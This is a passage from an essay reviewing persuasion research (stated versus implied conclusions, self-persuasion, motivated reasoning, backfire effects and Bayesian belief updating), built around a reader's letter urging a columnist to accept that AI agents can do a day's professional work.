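The result for conclusions is typical of research on wording. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) gathered meta-analyses of 30 choices a writer might face, such as whether to tell a story or use humour, covering 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. The typical difference between the better and the worse option was about *r* = 0.10. If persuasiveness were scored like an IQ test, that would be a difference of about 3 points.

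O'Keefe and Hoeken reanalysed the 17 studies, which had 3,110 participants, and again found an average effect of 0.10 in favour of stating the conclusion. The 95% prediction interval ran from −0.19 to 0.37. At the top of that range, stating the conclusion would convince about 69 people in 100 and leaving it out would convince 31, while at the bottom the figures would be 41 and 59. If the effects in different settings follow a bell curve, leaving the conclusion out would work better in between a fifth and a quarter of settings.

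Advice that depends on the setting, such as stating the conclusion except to involved readers, may not work much better than general advice. O'Keefe and Hoeken examined 93 results that applied under one condition, for example only to messages in print, and 214 that applied under two at once. On the whole, the differences in persuasiveness were no larger than when no condition was specified. Even when they took the strongest result for each choice of wording, one condition typically raised the correlation by only 0.06. The direction of the effect also remained hard to predict, as 97% of the prediction intervals under one condition and 99% of those under two still included effects in both directions.

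This is weaker evidence against such rules than the percentages suggest. Only 15 of the 30 choices had enough studies to test even one condition, and most of the conditions tested were easy to look up in a published paper, such as the audience's sex or the medium. A subtler condition may still matter, perhaps whether readers already know what the writer thinks, but a single experiment is unlikely to establish it. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculate that a study needs about 780 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10, and the median study in their collection had 161. A study of that size would miss such a difference about three times in four, so it isn't surprising that small experiments on involved readers or opponents contradict each other.

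O'Keefe and Hoeken suggest that advisers recommend the option that does better on average, while admitting that it will sometimes be the wrong choice and will probably make little difference. For conclusions, this means advising people, with modest confidence, to state them. The research does not support promising that sceptics will be persuaded if left to draw the conclusion themselves, since leaving it unstated persuades less on average.

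A few choices seem to matter more, such as how much evidence to include. Across 31 studies, messages with more evidence were more persuasive than messages with less (*r* = 0.23, prediction interval 0.04 to 0.40). Only one other prediction interval among the 30 was entirely above zero, and it was for a sales technique that briefly confuses people before giving them a reason to say yes. The columnist's reader would probably strengthen his case more by adding records than by agonising over his last sentence.

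### Three versions of the letter

All three versions of his letter could begin in the same way:

> Your column said that AI agents can't finish a day's professional work without constant correction. My firm gave an agent fifty software jobs that would each have taken an employee about a day. Managers accepted most of the results with few or no changes. I've attached the records of all fifty.

They would differ only in how they end:

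- **Commanding:** "No reasonable person could read these and still defend your column. You have to admit that agents can do this kind of work."
- **Silent:** The letter stops after the records.
- **Own view:** "I think they show that agents can do this kind of work, at least in software. I don't know whether the same is true of auditing."

The research favours the third ending because it states a conclusion, and a fairly specific one. Stating a conclusion helps slightly on average. Saying "I think" probably does little harm. *Variations of Standpoint Explicitness In Advertising* (2010) had 137 Dutch adults read an advertisement for a nasal spray that would help them breathe freely either "always" or "in most cases", and found the two versions equally persuasive. The study was too small to rule out a modest difference, but earlier studies of advertising claims had found the same.

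The sentence about auditing may make the message slightly less persuasive. In O'Keefe's summary of 65 studies, messages that mentioned an opposing consideration without answering it were slightly less persuasive than messages that ignored it (*r* = −0.05). Messages that raised an objection and refuted it did slightly better than those that ignored it (*r* = 0.08, from 42 studies). The reader can't refute this objection without records from auditors, but he should probably admit the limit anyway, because it is real and the columnist is likely to spot it.

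A letter that leaves its conclusion unstated should do slightly worse on average than one that states it. Its prospects are better here than in most of the experiments, because the first line reveals which side the writer is on and the columnist is probably alert to persuasion. But for the same reasons, she will know that he wants to change her mind. Omitting the conclusion only hides exactly what he wants her to believe, which also raises a question of honesty.

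The commanding letter should do worse than the third, because it makes the same basic point in freedom-threatening language. By the rough estimate in the previous section, the anger such language provokes reduces persuasion by about *r* = 0.05, which is less than the average benefit of stating a conclusion. If the two effects added up, the commanding letter would persuade slightly better than the one that leaves its conclusion unstated. But O'Keefe and Hoeken warn that such effects may not add up, and the estimate comes from health messages that didn't call anyone unreasonable, so the studies can't really rank these two letters. They do give little reason to think that leaving the conclusion unstated is safer than commanding.

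He could also save his view for the end of the letter, where the early experimenters put their conclusions. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and forearmed*, cite a review of 12 studies in which warning people before a message made it less persuasive (*r* = 0.18). In a 1970 experiment that Cruz describes, Linder and Worchel had people try to work out a message's conclusion and then told them what it was. This persuaded them more than stating the conclusion at the start. The columnist will guess from the first line that he disagrees with her, so he may gain little by waiting. But if he puts the records first, she can form her own view of them before she reads his.

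## Do people believe more firmly what they work out themselves?

A letter that leaves out its conclusion persuades slightly fewer readers on average, but it could still be better if the readers it does persuade stay persuaded for longer. Research on self-persuasion, in which people change their own minds with arguments they produce themselves, seems to support this possibility. Whether it supports leaving out the conclusion depends on what "working it out" means.

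The columnist has at least three ways to work out that agents can do a day's professional work. She might read the job records and infer it. An editor might ask her to write the case for agents, giving her the conclusion and leaving her to find the arguments. Or she might give an agent a day of her own work and look at the result.

| | What she starts with | What she supplies |
|---|---|---|
| **Inferring** | Someone else's evidence | The conclusion |
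| **Arguing** | A conclusion | The arguments for it |
| **Testing** | A question | The evidence and the conclusion |

The advice is to let people infer the conclusion themselves, but nearly all the research on self-persuasion is about arguing. Researchers have done very little work on testing. Examples would be Ethan Mollick's ten hours with AI and the mathematicians who changed their minds about AI after trying it on their own problems. But these people chose to run their tests, and no comparison group read about the same results instead, so we can't tell from their experience whether testing persuades better than reading.

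### From role-playing to self-persuasion

*Self-Persuasion in Media Messages* (Loman, 2019) traces the research to an experiment that Janis and King published in 1954. They had people give an informal talk in favour of a claim about cinemas, the meat supply or a cure for colds, while others listened. The speakers changed their opinions more than the listeners. In 1956 King and Janis had people give a speech against their own view of compulsory military service. Some improvised the speech and others read a prepared one. The two kinds of speech contained similar arguments, but the improvisers changed their minds more.

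Later researchers had people write essays or lists of arguments without an audience. They found similar effects on opinions about smoking, politics and university education, though reviews in the 1960s also noted experiments in which role-playing had no clear advantage. In 1999 the American social psychologist Elliot Aronson published a review called *The power of self-persuasion*. The strongest version of the case is in the description of one of his lectures, where he claims that self-persuasion has "more powerful, more permanent effects" than direct techniques such as advertising. He cites his work on racial prejudice in schools and risky sex among young adults, neither of which is a dispute about a fact.

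In the role-playing experiments, the researchers gave people a conclusion to argue for, such as that military service should be compulsory. The experiments therefore don't directly support the advice to leave the conclusion out.

Linder and Worchel's 1970 experiment came closer. They used a chain of seven arguments leading to the conclusion that cigarettes cause cancer, gave people between one and five of them, and asked for the rest. People who had to supply more of the chain agreed more with the conclusion. But the experimenters corrected any wrong steps, and the columnist will have nobody to correct hers when she reads the records.

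### Why might people's own arguments persuade them?

People may find their own arguments more convincing because they pick the ones that matter to them. Baldwin, Rothman and Vander Weg (2013), in *Examining Causal Components and a Mediating Process Underlying Self-Generated Health Arguments*, separated this from the effect of having written the argument. In their first experiment, 76 students wrote or read arguments for regular exercise, and rated their own arguments 0.63 standard deviations higher than other people's. In their second, 107 daily smokers wrote or read arguments for quitting, and the researchers varied whether the arguments matched each smoker's own concerns. The higher ratings seemed to come from this match rather than from authorship.

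If that is right, a persuader can get much of the benefit by finding out what someone cares about and writing to that. The columnist's reader could learn what she cares about from her columns. But most smokers already have some worry about smoking that an argument can address, while the columnist may not worry at all that she is wrong about agents, though she presumably cares about being accurate.

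People may also be less suspicious of their own arguments. *Self-persuasion as marketing technique* cites research in which people corrected for the influence of outside information but not for that of information they had produced themselves. Reactance should be weaker too, since nobody else is telling them what to think. This makes self-persuasion effective but also risky, because people are less likely to check an argument they aren't suspicious of.

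Memory is a third possible explanation. Slamecka and Graf described the generation effect in 1978. In a typical experiment, people read some pairs of words in full, such as "above–below", and complete others, such as "open–cl____". Later they remember the words they completed better than those they read. A 2007 meta-analysis by Bertsch and colleagues found that the effect held up across many procedures. Some later research suggests that the effect is larger when people have more freedom over what to produce. If so, writing an essay should help memory more than filling in a blank.

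This supports the advice less than it appears to. The effect often disappears when one group produces all the words and another reads them all. One explanation is that people who do both give more attention to the words they produce and less to the words they read. Separate groups are the relevant comparison here, because the columnist will receive only one version of the letter. More importantly, people can remember a claim without believing it, as the columnist might with an AI company's slogan.

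Dissonance, the explanation Aronson favoured, is the discomfort people feel when their beliefs or actions conflict. Someone who has just written an essay against her own opinion can't deny having written it, so she may ease the discomfort by changing the opinion. Dickerson and colleagues (1992), in *Using Cognitive Dissonance to Encourage Water Conservation*, explain that Aronson expected the strongest effects when people do something at odds with their view of themselves as good and competent. Having a choice also seems to matter. In a 1967 experiment by Linder, Cooper and Jones, students changed their opinions after agreeing to write such an essay for a small payment, but hardly at all when they had no choice.

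Reading the records would not commit the columnist to anything, so dissonance gives her no particular reason to accept them. It may even give her a reason not to. If agents can do the work, she has misinformed her readers, which conflicts with her view of herself as a competent journalist. Deciding that the records are unreliable would remove that conflict more easily than printing a correction.

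Researchers in the 1960s also suggested that arguing for the other side persuades people largely because it gets them to weigh that side's evidence fairly. This seems the most promising explanation for anyone who cares about truth, since fair weighing should help good evidence more than bad. But it requires the sceptic to make the opposing case herself, and she can read a letter of records without doing that.

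### When producing arguments helps less

A persuader can rarely get a stranger to write an essay, so some researchers have tried asking a question instead. In a 2018 article also called *Self-Persuasion in Media Messages*, Loman, Müller and colleagues compared posters that read "Why do you have to drink less alcohol?" with posters that read "You have to drink less alcohol!" and tested two milder pairs. In the first experiment, 131 people looked at a poster for ten seconds and then said their thoughts aloud for thirty. Those who saw a question gave an average of 2.0 arguments for drinking less, compared with 0.3 for those who saw a statement. They were also less annoyed (2.1 compared with 2.8 on a seven-point scale). But the two groups did not differ in their attitudes to drinking less or their intentions to do so.

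In the second experiment, 122 students sat in pairs in a mock bar for an hour with free drinks. Some had a poster with the question on the wall, some had one with the statement and some had none. The posters didn't affect whether students drank, and 42% didn't. Among those who did, students with the question drank the equivalent of about 380 millilitres of beer, compared with 470 for those with the statement.

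That result is fragile. The difference between the question and the statement was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for how much people usually drank. They had also excluded four people, including two students in the question group who had announced they would drink as much as possible. With those four included, there were only non-significant trends. Among everyone in the main analysis, including those who drank nothing, the question and statement groups drank almost exactly the same amount. The experiments show that a question can get people to produce arguments and can irritate them less than a statement does, but they are poor evidence that a question changes minds.

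The wording of the question matters too. "Why do you have to drink less alcohol?" presupposes that you do, and people who were asked it gave almost no arguments against drinking less. But if someone sends the columnist fifty records and asks "What do you make of these?", she can argue for either side. She will probably argue for her own, since she has had more practice at it, and may end up more convinced of her column.

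Loman discusses research by Müller, van Someren and colleagues in which people who produced a few arguments were more persuaded than people who produced many. A few arguments come to mind easily, and people seem to take that ease as a sign that the case is good. By the same reasoning, a sceptic who struggles to think of reasons she is wrong may conclude that there aren't many. Asking the columnist for one good reason would then be wiser than asking her for ten.

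She may change her mind less if she begins by imagining herself as someone who believes in AI agents. In three preregistered experiments with 2,734 people, reported in *Perspective Taking and Self-Persuasion*, Catapano, Tormala and Rucker (2019) found that people who took an opponent's perspective before arguing for the opposing view changed their attitudes less than people who simply argued for it. According to a summary by the Institute for Public Relations, those who imagined a political opponent came up with arguments that appealed to the opponent's values, which they themselves found unpersuasive. The exercise helped when they imagined someone who shared their politics but disagreed about the policy. This fits the smoking experiment, in which arguments worked when they matched people's own concerns.

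It also matters whom people are trying to convince. In *Self-Generated Persuasion*, Briñol, McCaslin and Petty (2012) ran four studies in which people produced arguments to convince either themselves or someone else. Arguing against their existing opinion persuaded people more when they were trying to convince themselves, while arguing for it persuaded them more when they were trying to convince someone else. The researchers attributed both results to effort, because people worked harder when they expected their audience to be hard to convince. A columnist who defends her existing opinions to doubtful readers every week is in the second situation.

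One result supports the advice's focus on intelligent people. In *Intelligence and opinion change through active participation*, Watts (1977) had 79 people write an essay from scratch, write one around three supplied points, or read persuasive messages. People with greater verbal ability changed their opinions more than others if they wrote from scratch and less if they only read, both immediately and two weeks later. Intelligent people may therefore be better than others at persuading themselves and at resisting what they read. But greater verbal ability did not lead to more opinion change among those given three points, and each group had only about 26 people. A letter full of records is also something to read, so the result gives at least as much reason to doubt that it would persuade a clever columnist as to expect that it would.

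### How long does the change last?

A firmer belief could be one that people keep for longer. To test whether people keep a conclusion longer when they infer it themselves, researchers would need to give everyone the same evidence, state the conclusion to only half of them, and ask everyone about it again weeks later. None of the self-persuasion experiments described here did that, though a few compared people's own arguments with supplied ones after a delay.

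*Counter-Attitudinal Advocacy* (Miller and Wozniak, 2001) is the most informative study. Its 60 introductory psychology students heard a short lecture and a 35-minute tape teaching that subliminal messages, which people can't consciously perceive, don't persuade anyone to buy things. One group then wrote an essay giving the arguments they found most convincing, whether from the lecture, the tape or their own thinking. A second group outlined the arguments they had heard, and a third wrote about extrasensory perception. Students rated from 1 to 6 how much they agreed that subliminal messages sell products, so a lower score meant a more accurate belief.

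| Essay | Straight afterwards | Nine weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Own choice of arguments | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| Outline of the arguments heard | 2.65 | 3.29 |
| Extrasensory perception | 2.95 | 3.20 |

Nine weeks later, students who chose their own arguments were still about a point ahead of those who outlined the supplied ones, though with groups of about 20 the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Six weeks after the essays, the researchers had also posted students what looked like a survey from the campus bookshop. Those who had chosen their own arguments were less interested in buying subliminal self-help tapes. This is reassuring because the survey had no obvious connection with the lesson, so students had little reason to give the answers their teacher wanted.

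It is less clear whether the belief itself was more durable. Both groups drifted back towards the myth, one by 0.45 points and the other by 0.64, but the groups were too small to tell those rates apart. The main difference was that the students who chose their own arguments started further ahead. It is also doubtful how much they worked out themselves, since their teacher had given them the conclusion and most of the arguments, and the essay was titled "The Evidence Against Subliminal Persuasion". They did choose which arguments to use, which again suggests that fit matters more than authorship.

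An earlier study of this kind, *Counterattitudinal Advocacy as a Means of Enhancing Instructional Effectiveness*, by Miller, Wozniak and colleagues, compared writing an essay against one of one's own mistaken beliefs with reading such an essay. Writing was more effective than either reading or ordinary teaching. Baldwin and his co-authors followed up their smokers after a month and estimated that writing their own arguments made the smokers more likely to try to quit. They estimated this effect indirectly, through how highly the smokers had rated the arguments, and it concerns behaviour rather than belief.

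Opinions that people take from others can also last. *Discovery of Reliable Attitude Change Persistence Resulting from a Transmitter Tuning Set* describes four studies with 208 students and 300 other adults, all of whom read a persuasive message written by someone else. Some expected to pass its contents on to others, and two to five months later they had kept more of their changed attitudes than those who had no such expectation. This result applies directly to the columnist, who reads much of her post with writing about it in mind.

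Chaiken (1980) offers a simpler explanation of why some changes of opinion last. She found evidence that changes prompted by a message's content last longer than changes prompted by who delivered it. On this account, changes last because people think about the arguments, which they can do whether or not someone has told them the conclusion. For example, some people whom an AI model talked out of a conspiracy theory still doubted it two months later, although the model had supplied both the evidence and the conclusion.

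None of these studies shows that people keep conclusions they infer for longer than ones a writer states, let alone by as much as in the invented example of the 100 readers. Leaving the conclusion out makes an argument slightly less persuasive on average at first, and nobody has measured a later gain that would make up for this.

### Working it out can entrench a mistake

The advice also assumes that people who reason for themselves will reason towards the truth. The clearest test comes from competitive debating, where chance decides which side people argue for. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. Debaters learned the topic and their side, prepared for 15 minutes without research, and then estimated how likely various factual statements were to be true. Accurate estimates gave them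 a better chance of a cash prize. In a debate on the European Union's freedom of movement, one statement was that over 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area (Europe's passport-free travel zone) did the UK more harm than good.

Before the debate began, the two sides' estimates differed by 7.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100, with each side leaning towards the facts that suited it. Debaters were also more confident, by 5.9 points, that their side of the question would win in the other rooms, where they weren't speaking. Sides were assigned at random, so these gaps can't be due to people choosing the side they already believed. The two sides' attitudes, measured by which charities they chose to support, didn't differ reliably until after the debate.

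An hour of debate did not clearly bring the two sides together. Afterwards, the gap was 5.1 points in factual beliefs and 7.9 in confidence, and neither change was statistically reliable. Debaters had been listening, since on average they could give 3.5 arguments for the other side, up from 2.8. At the two competitions where the researchers asked again on the second day, about 80% of the post-debate gap in factual beliefs remained, even though most debaters had argued about something else in between.

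Raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference either, so debaters were probably not just saying what suited their side. Their beliefs had become less accurate, and this cost them money. The judges, who answered the same questions without a side to defend, had a 69% chance of winning a prize, and the debaters about 65%. Some of that gap may exist because the judges knew more.

These effects are modest. They were about a fifth of the average in comparable laboratory studies, and a gap of 7 points between two sides means that each moved by only 3 or 4. Still, they appeared after just 15 minutes, in people who knew their side had been assigned by chance. Schwardmann and his co-authors attribute part of the effect to how debaters prepared: they spent their time on arguments for their own side, then failed to allow for that when they judged the facts. Many people who infer a conclusion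 from evidence must make the same mistake, because they too know best the arguments they have spent time on.

*Debunking*, a meta-analysis covering 6,878 people, found a similar pattern for misinformation. Corrections reduced belief in false claims by more than a standard deviation on average, but a good deal of false belief remained (0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations). More of it remained, and corrections worked less well, when people had produced reasons for the claim before learning it was false. This comparison is between experiments that may have differed in other ways, but the result is what one would expect if self-persuasion works for false claims as well as true ones.

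People may keep their reasons for believing a claim after the claim itself is discredited. *Debunking health myths on the internet* describes a common explanation for this, in which people build a simple causal story around a claim and a bare correction leaves a gap in that story. If the columnist has explained to herself that agents fail because they lose track of long tasks, fifty successes won't show her what is wrong with that explanation. The letter would be stronger if it described how the agent kept track. The American Psychological Association's *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* similarly recommends explaining in detail why a false claim is wrong. However, *Debunking* found that detailed corrections were associated with both larger reductions in false belief and more of it persisting, perhaps because people write detailed corrections for the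 myths that are hardest to correct.

### People who argue one side for a living

A debater may defend a position in the morning and attack a similar one that afternoon, whereas a columnist known for doubting AI tends to keep her side for years and has to find new arguments for it in each column. If 15 minutes of preparation can shift beliefs about facts, years of it may well do more, though the debating results don't show how much, and the effect could level off after the first few columns. She also chose her side, presumably because she found the evidence for it convincing, and her long record of arguing for it isn't a sign that she is wrong.

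Expecting to persuade others may be enough to distort someone's judgement. *Persuasion and self-persuasion* (2020), a post about research by some of the same economists, describes an experiment in which people took an intellectual test and then bet on how well they had done. Those who knew they could earn money by persuading others that they had done well were more confident that they had, although overconfidence made their bets worse. Confidence also made people more persuasive, so people who persuade for a living may do better if they convince themselves.

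All of this applies equally to commentators who make a living from enthusiasm about AI and to the people who sell it. It also applies to the columnist's reader, who is probably surer of his conclusion now that he has kept records of fifty jobs, chosen which facts to mention and written a letter defending them.

Experience offers partial protection. Among the debaters, the gap in factual beliefs was about 10 points for the less experienced half and 4 for the more experienced half, but both halves were equally overconfident about the strength of whichever side they had drawn. If columnists are similar, a veteran may describe the facts about AI agents quite accurately and still overrate the case she builds from them. Fifty records would then help her less than a good argument about what follows from the facts she already accepts.

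The debates did narrow one kind of disagreement. Before the debates, debaters' factual beliefs also leaned towards their own politics, by 4.6 points. Afterwards this gap was 1.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Schwardmann and his co-authors suggest that it narrowed because many debaters were not defending their own politics then, whereas all of them were defending the side they had drawn. The columnist may likewise find it easier to learn from a private letter she need not answer than from a public challenge she has to answer in her next column.

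## Are intelligent people and experts harder to persuade?

Intelligent people might be the hardest to persuade, because they can think of more reasons why unwelcome evidence doesn't count. The columnist, for example, could probably find more fault with fifty job records than most of her readers could. In what psychologists call motivated reasoning, the wish to reach a particular conclusion steers someone's thinking alongside, or instead of, the wish to be accurate.

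### How wishes can steer reasoning

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) distinguished accuracy goals from directional goals. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, while people with a directional goal want a particular answer. Kunda argued that both goals affect which memories and methods people draw on. A student who wants to believe she will do well may recall her good marks more easily than her bad ones and come up with a theory about why her personality suits academic work, without noticing that she also knows enough to argue the opposite.

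Kunda thought there was a limit to this. People try to build a case that would convince a neutral observer, and they reach the conclusion they want only if they can build one. Strong arguments can therefore force them to accept things they would rather not believe. Intelligence might loosen this limit, since a clever person can build more cases, or tighten it, since she can also see when a case is weak.

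Accuracy goals often seem to help. In several experiments that Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions and stereotypes. The American psychologist Philip Tetlock found that this expectation helped only if people had it before they saw the evidence. Wanting to be accurate isn't always enough, because some errors persist when people don't know a better method. The columnist has to justify her views in print every week, which may make her careful, but by now she usually knows which view she will be defending.

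### An experiment on the death penalty

The classic evidence that people judge research by its conclusion is Lord, Ross and Lepper's *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979). They chose 48 Stanford students, half firmly in favour of the death penalty and half firmly against it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other that it didn't, along with criticisms of both. The students then rated the studies on scales from −8 to 8.

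Supporters of the death penalty rated how well two studies were done, giving 1.5 to the one that found deterrence and −1.6 to the one that didn't. Opponents gave the same studies −2.1 and −0.3. Both groups also said the mixed evidence had strengthened their views, with supporters reporting that they moved 1.5 points further in favour and opponents 1.7 points further against. If these reports are accurate, giving balanced evidence to people who disagree drives them further apart.

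*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) repeated Lord and his co-authors' procedure with 118 people and got much the same results, but interpreted them differently. All 48 of the original students had read the same mixed evidence, so there was no comparison group to show what effect it had. Lord and his co-authors had also asked the students how much their views had changed, instead of comparing their views before and after. None of the later studies that made this comparison found that the two sides had moved apart on average. One of them, *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), found that a few people did become more extreme.

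Guess and Coppock's 118 people were part of a larger experiment with nearly 700, which randomly assigned how many reports on each side people read. Each report against deterrence lowered belief in it by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale among those with the most extreme views on the death penalty, and by about 0.2 points among everyone else. Reports in favour raised belief by about 0.25 points among the less extreme. They had a smaller effect on the most extreme, which could have been due to chance. Attitudes to the death penalty moved less than beliefs about deterrence.

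People can therefore call a study poor and still move towards its conclusion. If the columnist replied by listing everything wrong with the fifty records, the records might still have raised her estimate.

### The backfire effect

A correction backfires when people believe the false claim more strongly after reading it. The idea became well known through *When Corrections Fail* (2010), by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. They had American students read mock news articles containing a misleading political claim, and added a correction to some versions. One article quoted President George W. Bush suggesting that his tax cuts had increased government revenue. Among conservatives, 36% of those who read no correction agreed with this, compared with 67% of those who read one. Not every correction in the study backfired, and the groups were small.

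Later researchers have mostly failed to find the backfire effect. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,100 people. They chose issues on which people seemed likely to resist, and found no correction that backfired. Guess and Coppock looked for backfiring in many subgroups and found only one weak sign of it, among people who said gun control mattered little to them. One would expect these people to resist least, and the result disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons.

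The effect may still occur in some conditions. *The Fairest Test* describes experiments with counter-arguments tailored to the issues each participant cared about most. Mild counter-arguments made people less certain, while vitriolic ones made their attitudes more extreme. The hostility could have caused this, rather than the evidence. A civil persuader has little reason to fear that sending evidence will make matters worse.

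### Does skill with numbers make bias worse?

Even if evidence rarely backfires, intelligent people might be better than others at avoiding its implications. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2013), Kahan, Peters and colleagues tested this with 1,111 American adults. They used word problems to measure numeracy, the ability to reason with numbers. They then showed each person the results of one invented study, about either a skin cream or city bans on carrying concealed handguns.

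*Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (Yu and Opfer, 2024) gives the numbers of cities from one version of the gun study. The original table does not include the percentages in the last column.

| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cities with a ban** | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| **Cities without a ban** | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Crime rose in a smaller share of the cities with a ban, so those cities did better. The ban looks harmful at first glance because 223 is much larger than both 75 and 107. The researchers could make the same numbers support the opposite conclusion by swapping the headings "crime rose" and "crime fell". The skin cream versions also used these numbers.

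Most people (59%) got the problem wrong. Among roughly the most numerate tenth, 75% answered correctly when it was about skin cream, but only 57% when it was about guns. Kahan and his co-authors found that numeracy helped much more when the right answer suited a person's politics. Highly numerate conservatives were 21 percentage points more likely than less numerate ones to answer correctly when the data showed that the ban increased crime, but only 3 points more likely when they showed that it reduced crime. Among liberals, the advantage was 11 points when the data showed an increase and 32 when they showed a reduction.

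As a result, politics divided the highly numerate more than it divided others. Among the highly numerate, people whose politics fitted the right answer did 45 points better than people whose politics didn't. Among the less numerate, the gap was 25 points. Kahan and his co-authors argue that people stopped at the easy, wrong reading when they liked it and looked harder when they didn't, and that the numerate ones who looked harder found the right answer. On this account, the columnist would go through a report of an agent's success line by line but accept a story about its failure without checking.

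The finding was imprecise, as the difference between the two gaps was 20 points with a margin of error of 16, so it could have been as small as 4. A guest post for Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), questioned whether an early failure to repeat the result was a convincing test, because that study was mainly about a way to reduce bias. Kahan and Peters also argued that such failures might be due to small and unrepresentative samples.

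Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, list ten earlier attempts by other teams to reproduce Kahan's finding. One team, in Australia, found the same pattern, six did not, and three had mixed results. One of the mixed results came from *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson and colleagues, 2021), which repeated the original experiment on a large scale.

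Stagnaro and his co-authors then ran a test designed to meet Kahan and Peters's objection. They used a representative sample of 2,355 Americans, about twice the original study's, and checked with one of the original researchers that the sample was good enough. Each person saw a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation. People were 9.3 points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics. But numeracy improved accuracy by almost exactly the same amount whether the right answer suited them or not.

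On gun control, politics made a bigger difference among the less numerate half (19 points) than among the more numerate half (2 points), though this gap could have been due to chance. Political bias therefore seems real, but the best evidence does not show that people who are good with numbers have more of it.

Yu and Opfer's results suggest that confusion is a larger problem. About half of their 1,000 participants answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. When they replaced the table with two lines of equal length, each coloured to show the share of cities where crime rose or fell, people gave 75% more correct answers. The lines helped equally with questions about guns and skin cream, whether or not people welcomed the answer.

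A folder of fifty records leaves the columnist to decide which comparisons to make, and she may stop at the first one that suits her. Her correspondent could state at the top how many of the fifty jobs managers accepted with few or no changes, and how often they accept employees' work with equally few changes. She needs the second figure to judge whether the first is good.

Urging a sceptic to think harder would probably do less than giving her information. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* reports two large experiments in which information about a policy made people rely less on whether their party supported it, but effortful thinking by itself did not.

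### When two people trust a source differently

People may respond differently to the same evidence for reasons that have nothing to do with their wishes. Suppose an AI laboratory announces that its new agent can do a week of an accountant's work unaided. Before the announcement, two readers each gave that claim a 20% chance of being true. Both think the laboratory would be 90% likely to announce success if the claim were true. But the first thinks it would be 60% likely to make the same announcement if the claim were false, while the second thinks it would be only 10% likely.

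If 20 of 100 claims like this one were true, both readers would expect announcements for 18 of those 20. The first reader would also expect announcements for 48 of the 80 false claims, so 18 of the 66 announced claims would be true, and an announcement should raise this reader's confidence from 20% to 27%. The second would expect announcements for 8 of the false claims, so 18 of 26 would be true, and this reader's confidence should rise from 20% to 69%.

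The general rule is Bayes' theorem. If *p* is the probability someone gives a claim beforehand, *t* the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and *f* the probability of seeing it if the claim is false, then

new probability = *p* × *t* ÷ (*p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

Both readers started with the same belief and follow this rule exactly, but they end up 42 points apart because they trust the laboratory to different degrees. An enthusiast who saw the first reader move by only 7 points might accuse him of motivated reasoning. He might fairly reply that he distrusts the laboratory because it has something to sell.

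*The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation* (Druckman and McGrath, 2018) argues that most of the evidence for motivated reasoning about climate change doesn't distinguish people who reject a scientific report because they dislike its conclusion from people who want the truth but don't trust the scientists. People who distrust the scientists need evidence from a source they find credible, but those who dislike the conclusion have to stop needing it to be false.

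The first reader, for example, would learn little from hearing the laboratory repeat its announcement. But suppose an independent tester confirms the result, and the reader thinks this had a 90% chance of happening if the claim were true and a 10% chance if it were false. His confidence in the claim then rises from 27% to 77%, assuming the tester would not repeat the laboratory's mistakes.

Evidence can even lower a reader's belief in a claim without any fault in her reasoning. A third reader might think that a laboratory with a real success would usually publish its data, so a press release without data is a bad sign. If she thinks the probability of such a press release is 0.5 when a claim is true and 0.7 when it is false, her confidence in the claim should drop from 20% to 15%. To the laboratory, this would look like the backfire effect.

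People who start out more doubtful will also remain more doubtful. An accountant who gives the claim a 2% chance, and trusts the laboratory as much as the second reader does, should move to about 16%. She has taken the announcement just as seriously as the second reader, who is now at 69%. Experts often start with firmer views than other people because they know more, and this alone may make them seem stubborn.

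### Can researchers tell wishes from prior beliefs?

One obvious test of bias is whether someone would have accepted the same study if it had reached the opposite conclusion. Lord and his co-authors used roughly this comparison, as did Kahan and his. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that it often can't isolate the effect of what people want to be true, because changing a study's conclusion also changes other things, such as how well the conclusion fits what they already believe.

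Someone whose bathroom scales show that she has gained or lost ten kilos overnight will weigh herself again, whichever result she would prefer, because she has good reason to suspect the scales. Similarly, a person who has long believed that gun bans reduce crime may recheck a table that seems to show the opposite simply because it is surprising. In *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning* (2020), the same three researchers consider this problem in people who reason well. Such people may rely more on their existing beliefs, which could produce Kahan's pattern without any wish to protect a political identity.

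Yu and Opfer's results partly fit this explanation. They found motivated numeracy when they grouped people by their earlier opinions about gun control, but not when they grouped them by political identity. They had analysed data from 429 people before registering their plan, so the result needs repeating. Stagnaro and his co-authors didn't find it in their larger sample. Politics still made a difference of about 8 points in that sample after they accounted for prior beliefs, which suggests that beliefs are not the whole explanation.

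Elections can separate the effects of wishes and prior beliefs, because people often expect a result they don't want. PsyPost describes a study of Donald Trump's and Hillary Clinton's supporters in which wishes mattered more. People changed their expectations most when new polls pointed to the result they wanted. Most Trump supporters who expected Clinton to win did not give extra weight to polls that supported that expectation.

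Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, found another way to tell whether people want to be accurate or want to reach a particular conclusion. If they only want to be accurate, the order in which they receive information shouldn't affect what they finally believe. If they want a particular conclusion, their final belief depends on whether they know which conclusion that is before they see the rest of the evidence.

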